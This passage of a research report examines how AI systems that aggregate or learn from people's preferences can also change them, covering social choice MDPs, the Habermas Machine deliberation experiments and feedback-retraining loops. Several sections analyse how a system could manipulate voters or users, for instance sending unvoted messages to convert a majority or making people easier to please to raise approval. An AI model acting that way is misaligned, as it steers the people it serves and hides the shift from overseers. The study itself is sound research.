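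The chatbot in the field experiment argued against each person's existing view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. With equal numbers on each side and equal effects, the average opinion would not have moved. The experiment therefore did not measure a common shift, and 0.034 is used here only as an example of a small one. In the November experiment by Chen and colleagues, each chatbot also argued against the participant's view. An assistant with its own slant would push both sides in the same direction.

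Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual made them only about 0.4 points more persuasive, which they take as a sign that different people respond to the same message in fairly similar ways. If so, a slanted summary that an assistant gives to millions of readers should move most of them in roughly the same direction. But people use different assistants, whose slants may differ, and flattery moves each person further towards what they already think. Nobody has measured how much of AI's everyday influence is shared by all its users.

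A shift of one percentage point across a population can decide a close referendum, even if it seems negligible for a single voter. It also affects any reward function that a developer fits to the pooled answers.

Independent shifts in random directions cancel out in the average, but each person's opinion still changes. If a chatbot moved each person by 0.36 standard deviations in a random direction, the spread of opinions would grow by about 6% while the average stayed the same. A developer who checked only the average would miss this.

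## A group vote in theory: decisions that change the voters

When a group votes repeatedly, one decision can change many members' preferences before they vote on the next. Most voting theory leaves this out. Parkes and Procaccia (2013) modeled this effect in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, a decade before researchers began applying voting theory to chatbots.

The running example is MoveOn, an American advocacy organisation with more than five million members and a few staff. Ideally, the members' collective preferences determine which cause MoveOn campaigns for. But a campaign usually changes what the members think of the cause, so the staff need to choose the next cause using the changed preferences.

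### Preference profiles as states

The model is a Markov decision process, the framework that Carroll and colleagues later adapted for a single user. Parkes and Procaccia call their version a social choice MDP. Each state is a preference profile, which lists every member's ranking of the options. The actions are the options themselves, such as MoveOn's possible causes. When the group chooses option a, each member i moves from ranking sᵢ to a new ranking s′ᵢ with some probability, and the probability of the whole new profile is the product:

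P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s′₁ | s₁, a) × P₂(s′₂ | s₂, a) × … × Pₙ(s′ₙ | sₙ, a)

Multiplying the probabilities means that members respond to the decision independently. The decision can change their preferences, but they can't persuade each other within a step.

One of the paper's diagrams has three voters and two options, x and y. Whenever the group chooses x, voters 1 and 2 reverse their rankings. Voter 3 has a 50% chance of switching from y to x, and stays with x after switching. When voter 1 prefers x and the other two prefer y, y has a majority. If the group chooses x anyway, voter 1 switches to y, voter 2 switches to x, and voter 3 has a 50% chance of switching to x, which would give x a majority in the next round.

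A policy in this model picks an option for every possible profile, as a social choice function does, so Parkes and Procaccia can test policies against the axioms that voting theorists use to judge voting rules.

With three causes and 100 members, the number of possible profiles has 78 digits. Parkes and Procaccia make the problem manageable by sorting members into a few types, such as "moderate" and "progressive", and assuming that members of the same type respond to decisions in the same way. The staff then only need to know how many members of each type hold each ranking. With a single type, there are about 97 million cases, which a computer can handle.

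The paper treats these as changes in members' true preferences, not strategic changes in how they vote. But like the one-user model, it doesn't separate preferences from beliefs. *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability* (Boutilier and Procaccia, 2012) uses the same model and describes members as revising their beliefs about how good the options are.

### What a voting axiom checks

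A social choice MDP also needs a reward function. Parkes and Procaccia say that the reward goes to the designer, so it doesn't have to measure how well the members do. In one example, the designer has a favourite option and earns a reward whenever the group chooses it. In another, which rewards consensus, the designer earns 1 if the group chooses a Condorcet winner (an option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head majority vote) and 0 otherwise. This suits MoveOn because a campaign is more powerful when millions of people are united behind it. Later rewards count for less, because each step multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

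Parkes and Procaccia warn that the policy with the highest total reward may break basic voting axioms. If the reward is for choosing a favourite option, the best policy ignores the members and always chooses that option. Rewarding consensus can have a similar result. Suppose X is the Condorcet winner today, but a campaign for X would permanently divide the members, while a campaign for Y would permanently unite them behind Y. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing X gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later. Choosing Y gives nothing now and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 later. The best policy therefore chooses Y against today's majority, because doing so creates a more united majority later.

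Their solution is to look for the best policy among those that satisfy a chosen axiom. This is easiest for axioms they call local. An axiom is local if it amounts to a list of permitted options for each profile, regardless of what the policy does in any other profile. Three well-known axioms are local:

- **Unanimity.** If every member ranks an option first, the group chooses it.
- **Pareto optimality.** If every member prefers x to y, the group doesn't choose y.
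- **Condorcet consistency.** If there is a Condorcet winner, the group chooses it.

To enforce a local axiom, the designer gives every forbidden choice a reward of minus infinity and then solves the problem as usual. Checking the result requires only a profile and the option chosen there, not the members' earlier preferences or the reasons they changed.

Other axioms compare what the policy would choose in different profiles. Nondictatorship, for example, requires that no single member gets their favourite in every profile, but it doesn't cover how the group moves between profiles. In the full version of the paper, Parkes and Procaccia point out that a policy can pass this test even if it picks the same member's favourite in every profile the group can reach. That is a serious gap if the policy affects which profiles the group reaches.

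### A hundred people and two options

An example made up for this report shows what checking one profile at a time can miss. An AI system serves 100 people, of whom 60 want A and 40 want B. In each round, it provides either A or B to everyone. A is worth 0.6 to each person who wants it, and B is worth 0.8 to each person who wants it. Nobody gains from the option they don't want. Each round of B also causes ten people to switch from wanting A to wanting B, while a round of A doesn't change anyone's preference.

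In the first round, A is worth 60 × 0.6 = 36 in total and B is worth 40 × 0.8 = 32. But B has 50 supporters in the second round and 60 in the third, so its value rises to 40 and then 48.

| Number of rounds | Total for always A | Total for always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 32 |
| 2 | 72 | 72 |
| 3 | 108 | 120 |

Over three rounds, B is the best policy, and no mixture of A and B does better. As with the one-user recommender that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, a small loss at first makes larger gains possible later.

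Pareto optimality doesn't prevent this, because the axiom applies only when everyone agrees, and 40 people prefer B from the start. Requiring the system to follow the majority in every round does prevent it. A wins the first vote by 60 to 40 and, since it converts nobody, wins every later vote too. The system loses 12 points over the three rounds.

Now suppose the system can also send messages that each convert ten people from A to B. Nobody votes on the messages. If the system sends two before the first vote, B has 60 supporters and A has 40. Majority rule then requires the system to provide B, which is worth 48 in the first round instead of 36.

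The system follows the majority in every profile, so it breaks none of the axioms above. A short horizon no longer helps either. Without messages, the system had to provide an unpopular option to convert anyone, and it lost 4 points in the first round by doing so. Sending messages loses it no points, so influence is worthwhile even if the system looks only one round ahead.

The social choice MDP cannot represent such a message, because its only actions are the options on the ballot. If a designer added messages to the actions, a policy would consist of a voting rule and a plan for sending messages, and the axioms would apply only to the voting rule.

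Human campaigners also send messages between votes, but few people think this makes majority rule a bad rule. The axioms were meant to judge how a rule handles votes, and majority rule handles them well here. The problem comes from using the axioms to judge a system that both counts the votes and talks to the voters. An AI assistant that collects a group's views might also summarise the options and answer questions about them, so it would have many chances to send similar messages.

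### Judging by the first profile and the last

Whether the messages made things better depends on which profile does the judging. The table gives the value of one round.

| Profile | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| First (60 want A, 40 want B) | 36 | 32 |
| Last (40 want A, 60 want B) | 24 | 48 |

The group should have A according to the first profile and B according to the last. Arrow foresaw this difficulty if a method of choice can affect the values it is supposed to serve.

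*Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) can record both verdicts by giving each voter a separate ranking for each possible state of the world. A person could rank A first in a world where nobody has sent them a message and B first in a world where somebody has. This describes the situation more fully than a single ranking does, but a designer who can bring about either world still has to decide which ranking to use.

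Unlike in the one-user case, most people in the group case never change their minds. Forty want A throughout, 40 want B throughout, and 20 switch from A to B. The choice of profile matters only for the 20 who switch. The 40 who always want A lose 0.6 each per round under either profile, because the system persuaded other people to outvote them. Someone who thinks the 20 converts have no complaint, perhaps because they are happy with B, still has to consider the loss to these 40.

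The converts also affect the total, since each gets 0.8 from B, compared with 0.6 from A before switching. Adding these numbers assumes that they are on the same scale, both across people and for the same person before and after switching. Comparisons between options can't establish this.

### Good outcomes that an axiom rules out

Requiring the system to satisfy an axiom in every round can also prevent changes that people would welcome. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, replace the rankings in the social choice MDP with utilities, which measure how much each member values each option. They prove that a reward function meeting four standard conditions must rank the options by the sum of the members' utilities. They then propose that the best policy is the one with the highest expected discounted total of these rewards over time.

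One of the four conditions is a version of Pareto optimality. If everyone prefers x to y, choosing x must earn a higher reward in that round. But the best policy may still choose y if y leads to much higher utilities later. Such a policy violates the Pareto axiom that Parkes and Procaccia apply to policies, under which the group must never choose y when everyone prefers x.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each member of a club values an evening of cards at 2 and a first evening of dancing at only 1. After that first evening, each would value dancing at 4. Over three evenings, cards give each member 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 and dancing gives 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. Since everyone prefers cards on the first evening, the Pareto axiom rules out dancing. The same is true on every later evening, so the club never dances and its members never learn that they would come to prefer it.

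Parkes and Procaccia defend the axiom by saying that MoveOn's members would be outraged if they all preferred one cause and the organisation chose another. Kulkarni and Neth accept that the axiom may be compelling in some settings, such as a series of votes, but not when the aim is the group's long-term welfare. They conclude that some traditional axioms lose their justification when preferences change.

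Keeping the axiom can rule out good changes as well as bad ones, and dropping it allows both. The axiom keeps the club from dancing, but the same numbers could describe a club that takes up slot machines, and then many people would welcome the protection. Kulkarni and Neth's criterion treats these two clubs identically. It scores each round by the utilities members have in that round, so it is a group version of the real-time reward objective. Unless it discounts the future heavily, it also favours converting people to B in the hundred-person example.

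A club whose members are told what dancing is like could vote to try it for three evenings. This would satisfy the Pareto axiom if the ballot listed whole plans instead of single evenings. But the members would have to predict their later preferences and accept them as a good basis for the decision. The 40 loyal supporters of A would have no reason to accept a plan that converts their allies.

### Ordinary voting rules as ways to steer a group

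A voting rule can be the best way to change a group's preferences even if it looks static. Boutilier and Procaccia prove this for a family of rules that choose the option closest to unanimous support. To measure closeness, a designer first defines the distance between any two rankings. An option's distance from unanimity is then the total distance that members' rankings would have to move for everyone to put that option first.

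The Borda count belongs to this family. With three options, it gives an option two points for each member who ranks it first, one for each who ranks it second, and none for each who ranks it last. Moving an option from second to first place takes one swap of neighbouring options, and moving it up from last place takes two. The option with the most points is therefore the one that needs the fewest swaps to come first in every member's ranking.

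Boutilier and Procaccia construct a social choice MDP for each rule in the family. The reward in each round is the number of members who rank the chosen option first. Members who don't rank it first may move to the nearest ranking that does, and the further they have to move, the less likely they are to do so. Under the formula for the Borda count with three options and a discount factor of 0.9, members who rank the chosen option second move with probability 1, and those who rank it last move with probability of about 0.44. Under these assumptions, the Borda count is the best policy for earning reward over time, and it earns that reward partly by moving everyone towards agreement, which Boutilier and Procaccia describe as "nudging" society towards consensus.

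Reward learning from pooled comparisons also ranks responses by the Borda count under ideal conditions. Boutilier and Procaccia chose the probabilities to make their theorem work and have no evidence that real people behave like this, so the theorem doesn't show that training a chatbot this way steers its users. The theorem does show that nobody can tell from a rule alone whether it follows a group's preferences or changes them, because that depends on how people respond to the rule's decisions.

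Getting that information is the hardest part of using the model. Parkes and Procaccia take the probabilities as given and suggest that designers could estimate them with machine learning or with methods from marketing and psychology. They think even a rough division of members into types would be an improvement for organisations like MoveOn. Boutilier and Procaccia, however, say the probabilities may be impossible to obtain. Good estimates would also be useful to a designer who wanted to manipulate the group, because they show which decisions convert which members.

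### What alignment researchers took from social choice theory

By 2013, social choice theory had a way to drop the assumption that preferences are fixed. Parkes and Procaccia, who had been presenting the work in seminars since 2010, had also suggested applying it to recommender systems. In their example, a system recommends one product at a time, and users move it up or down in their rankings after trying it. The designer may want to promote a particular product, but must do so while respecting the users' preferences. This is an early description of an influence incentive, although Parkes and Procaccia present it as an application and not as a danger.

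*Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh, 2023), a later review of research on repeated elections, distinguishes preferences that change for outside reasons from "adaptive" preferences, which change because of earlier decisions. It cites Parkes and Procaccia's paper as its example of research on adaptive preferences. Its other examples of research on changing preferences all concern outside reasons.

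Alignment researchers have borrowed heavily from social choice theory, but mostly from the part that takes preferences as given. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use the theory to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes, and how to combine it. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several responses to each prompt, and an explicit voting rule turns the jurors' rankings into a collective ranking for training the model.

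Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that methods for collecting feedback often assume well-defined and consistent preferences, which real people don't always have. They ask whether the "true" values behind people's answers correspond to anything real, and whether a developer could abuse the power to correct answers by removing inconvenient ones. They also mention that some evaluators may be influenced by others, which could be a reason to weight evaluators' answers unequally. But they don't discuss a system that changes the preferences it learns from, or cite Parkes and Procaccia's paper.

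The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues doesn't cite it either, although Procaccia co-wrote the survey. Its closing section on related research discusses "preference collapse", in which a trained model's responses become less varied and favour majority views. This is a change in the model's output, not in what people want. The survey comes closest to preference change in its discussion of personalisation, where it warns that adapting a model to each user may narrow the information they see and reinforce their existing views. It gives this as a reason to limit personalisation but doesn't consider how reinforced views would affect the next round of feedback.

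Researchers have sensible reasons to leave preference change out. Combining conflicting answers is already hard when the answers stay the same, and nobody has reliable estimates of how a chatbot's responses change its users' preferences. Developers also often collect feedback from paid annotators, whom the finished model may hardly affect. But Halpern and colleagues stress that alignment ultimately depends on the model's behaviour after training, and they judge that behaviour by the preferences of a given population. In a social choice MDP, those preferences also depend on the model's behaviour, so a model can score well either by serving people's preferences or by changing them.

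## A group in practice: the Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI system that combines a group's views and, as a side effect, changes them. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people would come to agree if they could discuss things under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of it on 5,734 people in the UK. David Parkes, one of the researchers, helped develop the social choice MDP, but the machine has no model of how people's positions will change.

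### From opinions to a group statement

The machine deals with each person privately, and the members of a group never talk to each other. In the main experiments, groups of about five people discussed three questions in an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question went through these steps:

1. Each member writes a short paragraph giving their opinion and their reasons.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
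3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats the process to produce several finalists.
5. The members rank the finalists, and the same rule picks a winner from their real rankings.
6. Each member writes a critique of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the members rank these too.
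7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The Schulze method is Condorcet consistent and prevents very similar candidates from splitting the vote. The predictions in step 3 come from a Bradley-Terry model trained on earlier participants' rankings. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), says that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win people's endorsement.

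To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. These mediators weren't professionals, but they received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were about 20% longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

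Critiques also helped. In the main experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64–68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements did not incorporate the critiques. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that did.

### How people's positions moved

Participants rated their positions on the questions before and after the hour. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. Across three samples totaling 1,692 people, the score rose by about eight points on average. On any one question, the score would rise by that much if one person in every fifth group crossed over to the majority. In the first sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

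Another 372 people rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement didn't change, so reading other people's views doesn't seem to be enough. This control group had no mediator, but it also wrote no critiques, which might also explain the result. However, groups that wrote no critiques seemed to converge in a similar way when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the convergence may come from private mediation in general.

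People moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority side grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority side in 20–26%. The statements, however, gave more weight to minority opinions after revision. Members of the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and in a text analysis their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

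The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Every group discussed the same nine questions over three weeks. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them, though the evidence is weaker for the last three in the table.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
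| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

Giving in to the majority in their group doesn't easily explain the asylum result, since fewer than half of the participants beforehand held the view that gained support. They may have found the arguments convincing, or the machine's statements may have been slanted. The researchers tested for a slant by checking whether groups moved further towards agreement when more of their statements leaned that way. They found no significant relationship, but the estimate was positive (0.11, with a standard error of 0.07), so the test doesn't rule one out. The test would also miss a slant in the choice of arguments. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so there is no comparison group to show how opinions would have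 moved without it.

If the machine did cause these shifts, using more groups would not average them out, because the groups moved in the same direction.

### Before or after the discussion

A government that wanted to follow the assembly on asylum would need to know whether to use members' preferences from before or after the discussion. Beforehand, 39% wanted easier entry. Afterwards, a bare majority of 51% did, although in a sample of 200 that is statistically indistinguishable from 49%.

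The winning statement draws on both profiles, because its content comes from opinions that people wrote at the start, but they vote on it after reading it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine infers people's rankings instead of asking for them. Participants can vote on the finalists, but they never see the drafts that lost the simulated election.

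The inferred rankings also mix the two profiles. The model that produces them takes only what a person has written so far as input, but it was trained on rankings that earlier participants gave after reading the statements. It therefore predicts how someone with a given opinion will rank a statement after reading it, including any effect the reading has on their views. In this respect it resembles the final reward objective for a single user.

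Participants' reports suggest that the statement sometimes put their existing view into better words. In 67% of rounds, they said the final statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did, but in 60% they reported no change of view. So in at least a quarter of rounds, people preferred the group's statement without thinking they had changed their minds.

### Why discussion is supposed to change preferences

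Deliberative democrats, who think that democracy needs reasoned discussion as well as voting, would use the later profile. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) describes a "mixed model" in which people deliberate and then vote, so that only their preferences after the discussion enter the voting rule. On this view, changing preferences is often the purpose of deliberation, because people who have heard the arguments know more and have thought harder about what they want.

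Discussion may also help with Arrow's problem. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, argue that deliberation can promote the conditions under which collective choices make sense. One such condition is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options fit on one line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. With three options, nobody ranks the middle one last.

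Suppose three people have to choose a power source. (The options come from List's work with colleagues, and the rankings are made up.)

| Person | Ranking before discussion | Ranking after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coal, gas, wind | Coal, gas, wind |
| 2 | Gas, wind, coal | Gas, wind, coal |
| 3 | Wind, coal, gas | Wind, gas, coal |

Before the discussion, majorities prefer coal to gas, gas to wind and wind to coal, which is a cycle. The group then learns that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between on both. Person 3, who cares most about clean air, moves gas above coal. The rankings now fit on a line from coal through gas to wind, and gas beats each of the other options by two votes to one. Nobody has changed their first choice, so they still disagree about what to do, but they now agree that the choice is a trade-off between cost and clean air.

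This seems to happen to some extent in practice. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) studied nine deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people spends a weekend discussing an issue and questioning experts. They measured the largest share of people whose rankings fitted a single line. Across 13 issues, this share rose by 10 percentage points on average. The rise was larger among people who knew more about the issue at the end (15 points, compared with 5 for the rest), which suggests that learning contributed. On the three most prominent issues, such as the future of the British monarchy, the share did not rise on average.

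In the computer simulations reported in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021), discussion tends to create cycles instead of removing them when people are strongly biased towards their own opinions.

Even when discussion removes a cycle, the choice of line affects which option wins. In the power example, the group could have settled on a line with wind in the middle. If person 1 had then moved gas to last place and the others had kept their original rankings, the rankings would have been just as single-peaked, but wind would have won. A mediator that frames the issue could therefore influence the result without changing anyone's first choice. In the deliberative polls, the option that beat all others changed on eight of the 13 issues.

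The Habermas Machine experiments don't show whether the machine makes preferences more single-peaked. Participants rated a single position on each question, and a majority cycle needs at least three options. But they also ranked several statements in each round, and the data are public, so researchers could check whether the second rankings were closer to single-peaked than the first.

List also describes a theorem about any procedure that turns people's rankings before a discussion into rankings after it. It sets five conditions:

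- The procedure works for every possible profile.
- It gives everyone a proper ranking.
- It leaves a unanimous group unchanged.
- It doesn't always ignore a person's starting ranking when forming their new one.
- It bases people's new preferences between two options only on the group's earlier preferences between those two.

With three or more options, the only procedure that meets all five conditions is one in which nobody ever changes their mind. List thinks the last condition is probably too strict, because people can learn from how others rank a third option. But without that condition, people may be able to steer the discussion by misreporting their preferences. The Habermas Machine has this weakness too. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues say that it assumes people are sincere, and that some may learn to manipulate it after using it repeatedly.

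### Agreement by any route

The favourable view depends on good discussion, which List says must be about the issue and the reasons on each side, balanced, and civil. A mediator rewarded for endorsement could meet that standard, but it has an incentive to produce agreement in any way that works, much like a designer who rewards consensus in a social choice MDP. It could find something people already agree on, write something vague, leave out the disputed part, or make dissenters feel outnumbered.

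Some critics think that consensus is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised around reaching it. In response to a similar worry, Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement can also describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

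Some evidence suggests that the machine didn't bring people to agreement in the worst ways. Outside judges found its statements clearer and more informative than those of the human mediators, and the revised statements gave extra weight to dissenters' views. People who saw more statements leaning towards the majority weren't significantly more likely to move towards the majority's position. Participants also said they almost never felt unwanted pressure, but their reports are weak evidence, since the people whose moral judgements shifted after talking to a chatbot hadn't noticed any persuasion either.

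Training also gave the machine no long-horizon incentive of the kind in Theorem 1, because it picked each statement for its predicted ranking and was not rewarded for changing someone's position by the end of the hour. But a statement that persuaded people as they read it would tend to get better rankings, so training would favour more statements like it.

The experiment can't show how much of the convergence comes from rewarding endorsement, because no group had a mediator with a different goal. Even the human mediators earned their bonus by writing the statement the group preferred. In the deliberative polls, moderators didn't steer people towards or away from consensus, and agreement on the best option decreased on nine of the 13 issues. But the two kinds of study differ in too many ways to compare directly. A better test would train a second mediator to describe a group's disagreements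 as accurately as possible, and compare how far people's views moved with each mediator.

The researchers also didn't measure positions after each session ended, so the shifts may not have lasted. They didn't test whether people could give better reasons for their new positions, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a shift could come from a good argument, a false claim in another member's opinion, or a wish to fit in. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that pressure to conform can work even when people are wary of AI. In repeated games about describing things, people at first resisted expressions that seemed AI-generated, but accepted the AI agents' expressions more often as these came closer to the group's norm. This shows that a group can converge without anyone giving a reason, though choosing words in a game is very different from forming a political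 opinion.

AI can also help people discuss politics without drafting their agreement for them. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive political conversation an assistant that suggested how to word their messages. That person's partner rated the conversation more highly, and neither person's policy positions changed measurably. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had people think through their views, before they met in groups, with a chatbot that didn't argue for any position. In an experiment with 391 groups, this improved the quality of the discussion by 0.31 standard deviations compared with no preparation, and by 0.27 compared with reflecting alone.

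It isn't clear how the Habermas Machine would perform outside experiments. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes were real. They also warned that optimising for endorsement in very large groups could produce short, bland statements. For 1,000 residents, they suggested finding common ground within 100 groups of ten, then within clusters of ten groups, and finally across the clusters.

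Because people would still have to read and write a good deal, *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate in their place. That would create a new gap between the profiles, because the representatives could come to agree while the people they represent, having heard none of the arguments, still disagreed.

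## A whole population: models retrained on people they have influenced

A group that uses the Habermas Machine finishes its discussion and moves on. A chatbot's users keep coming back, and the developer can use their ratings to train the version they will talk to next. This creates a loop:

1. People use the current model and rate or compare its answers.
2. The developer pools these judgements and fits one reward function to them.
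3. The developer tunes the model to score well on that function.
4. People use the tuned model, which may change what they want.
5. Their new judgements help to train the next model.

Developers already do most of this, and only the fourth step is uncertain. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that developers mix in comparisons of their current models' answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-4o update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings.

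### What pooled comparisons reward

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that pooled Bradley-Terry training ranks answers as the Borda count would. For a given prompt, the Borda score of an answer y is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative, z:

Borda(y) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

At the best-fitting rewards, the derivative of the choices' likelihood with respect to each r(y) is zero, which gives

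average over z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = Borda(y)

The left-hand side is the expected share of comparisons that y wins under the fitted model. It is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward for each answer that can be adjusted independently. Real reward models score all answers with the same parameters, and they can rank an answer above one that every annotator prefers.

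A Borda score also depends on which alternatives people see, and in a retraining loop the model supplies them. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. If all three answers are equally common, B has the highest score, since everyone prefers it to C. But C has the lowest score, so a model tuned on these scores will produce it less often. Once C makes up less than a tenth of the alternatives, with A and B still equally common, A overtakes B. The pooled ranking has changed although nobody's preferences have, and a developer who saw only the rewards might think people had changed their minds.

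### Two answers and a drifting majority

Tuning turns the rewards into behaviour. If training finds the best policy, the tuned model gives each answer with probability

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) × e^(k × r(y))

Here π_base is the model before tuning, and ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The tilt strength k is higher when the penalty for drifting from the base model is weaker.

An illustration made for this text shows what can happen when the ratings depend on the policy. A prompt has two possible answers, and the base model gives each of them half the time. A share p of the population prefers the first answer. The fitted rewards then differ by the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so the tuned model gives the first answer with probability

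π = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose p starts at 0.55, the tilt strength is 2, and in each round p moves a fifth of the way towards π. In the first round, π is 0.599, so p rises to 0.560. In the second round, the developer collects new comparisons and tunes the base model again, and p rises to 0.571.

| Rounds completed | Share of people who prefer the first answer | How often the next model gives it |
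|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 56.0% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 57.1% | 64.0% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| 20 | 95.7% | 99.8% |

If only 45% of people had preferred the first answer at the start, the same process would have reduced that share to about 4%.

With a tilt strength of 1, π equals p and nobody's preference moves. Any higher tilt amplifies the majority, while a lower one pulls the population towards an even split. But at a tilt of 1, the model gives people the answer they prefer only 50.5% of the time, and it could raise this to 55% by always giving the majority's answer. A developer who wants satisfied users therefore has a reason to choose a higher tilt, even without any plan to change anyone's preferences.

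The drift in this example is an assumption. No study gives the figure of one fifth or shows that people generally move towards whichever answer a model gives most often. The first round's shift of one percentage point is about as large as the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion by a chatbot, but that chatbot was deliberately arguing for a position.

The result also depends on what else influences people. If p moves a fifth of the way towards the model in each round and a fifth of the way back towards its natural value of 55%, it stops at about 69%. The majority still grows, but it doesn't become the whole population.

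A model's answers can become one-sided even if people don't change. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* reports that developers periodically replace the base model with a newer one. Suppose that, in the example, each tuned model becomes the next base model, the tilt is 1, and the share of people who prefer the first answer stays at 55%. After ten rounds, the model gives that answer 88% of the time, because each round tilts an already tilted model. The paper's own analysis, which also keeps preferences fixed, finds a similar collapse towards extreme policies.

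### A stable model need not be a good one

When retraining stops changing a model, the model fits its users, but Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) explain in *Performative Prediction* why this fit isn't enough to be reassuring. They study predictions that affect what they predict. For example, a bank's forecast that a borrower will default leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

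Let D(θ) be the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. The model is performatively stable if no other model fits D(θ) better, so retraining on D(θ) returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if its error on D(θ) is no higher than any other model's error on the data that other model would produce. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a model as stable when the data it induces cannot refute its optimality.

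One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose, for illustration, that a model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ and that the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable model has θ = 0.25 and gives heads a probability of 75%, which matches the true probability. The optimal model has θ = 0.33 and gives heads a probability of 83%, when the true probability is 77%. Its average squared error is still lower (0.183 compared with 0.188), because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, and this reduces the error by more than the inaccurate forecast adds.

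In the two-answer example with a tilt of 2, the population can end up with everyone preferring the first answer or everyone preferring the second, and both outcomes are stable. In either case, the ratings show that the model is giving people what they want, so a developer would find nothing to correct. An even split would also persist, but the slightest imbalance would upset it.

An optimal model doesn't guarantee a good outcome for people either. The optimal coin model does better by making the coin more predictable, and a system scored on approval could do better by making people easier to please. This is the same real-time reward objective, applied to a population.

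Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the error function is curved enough and the data don't react too strongly to the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together, though how close depends on how strongly the data react. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error when each model's effect on the data is included.

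These results don't transfer directly to chatbots. In the framework, a model produces the same data no matter when someone deploys it. But people's preferences may depend on every earlier model they have used, so the same chatbot could get different ratings in 2026 than it would have got in 2023.

### Models in which the users change too

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) include this history in their mathematical model in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round, a model produces several candidates, and a user picks one according to an extended Bradley-Terry formula. The next model trains on the chosen items, and the user's preferences then move partway towards that model's average output.

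If the model trains only on these choices, any item with a large enough head start, both in the model's output and in people's preferences, eventually becomes the only thing the model produces and people want. If the developer mixes in enough outside reference data in every round, the system reaches the same stable point from any starting position. This prevents the takeover by one item, but it also means that people's initial preferences have no effect on where they end up, and that whoever chooses the reference data has more influence on the outcome than the users do.

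The researchers tested this with an image generator and simulated users. When users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane images rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cat images came to dominate in the same way. When 90% of the data was reference data, all ten kinds of image stayed about equally common.

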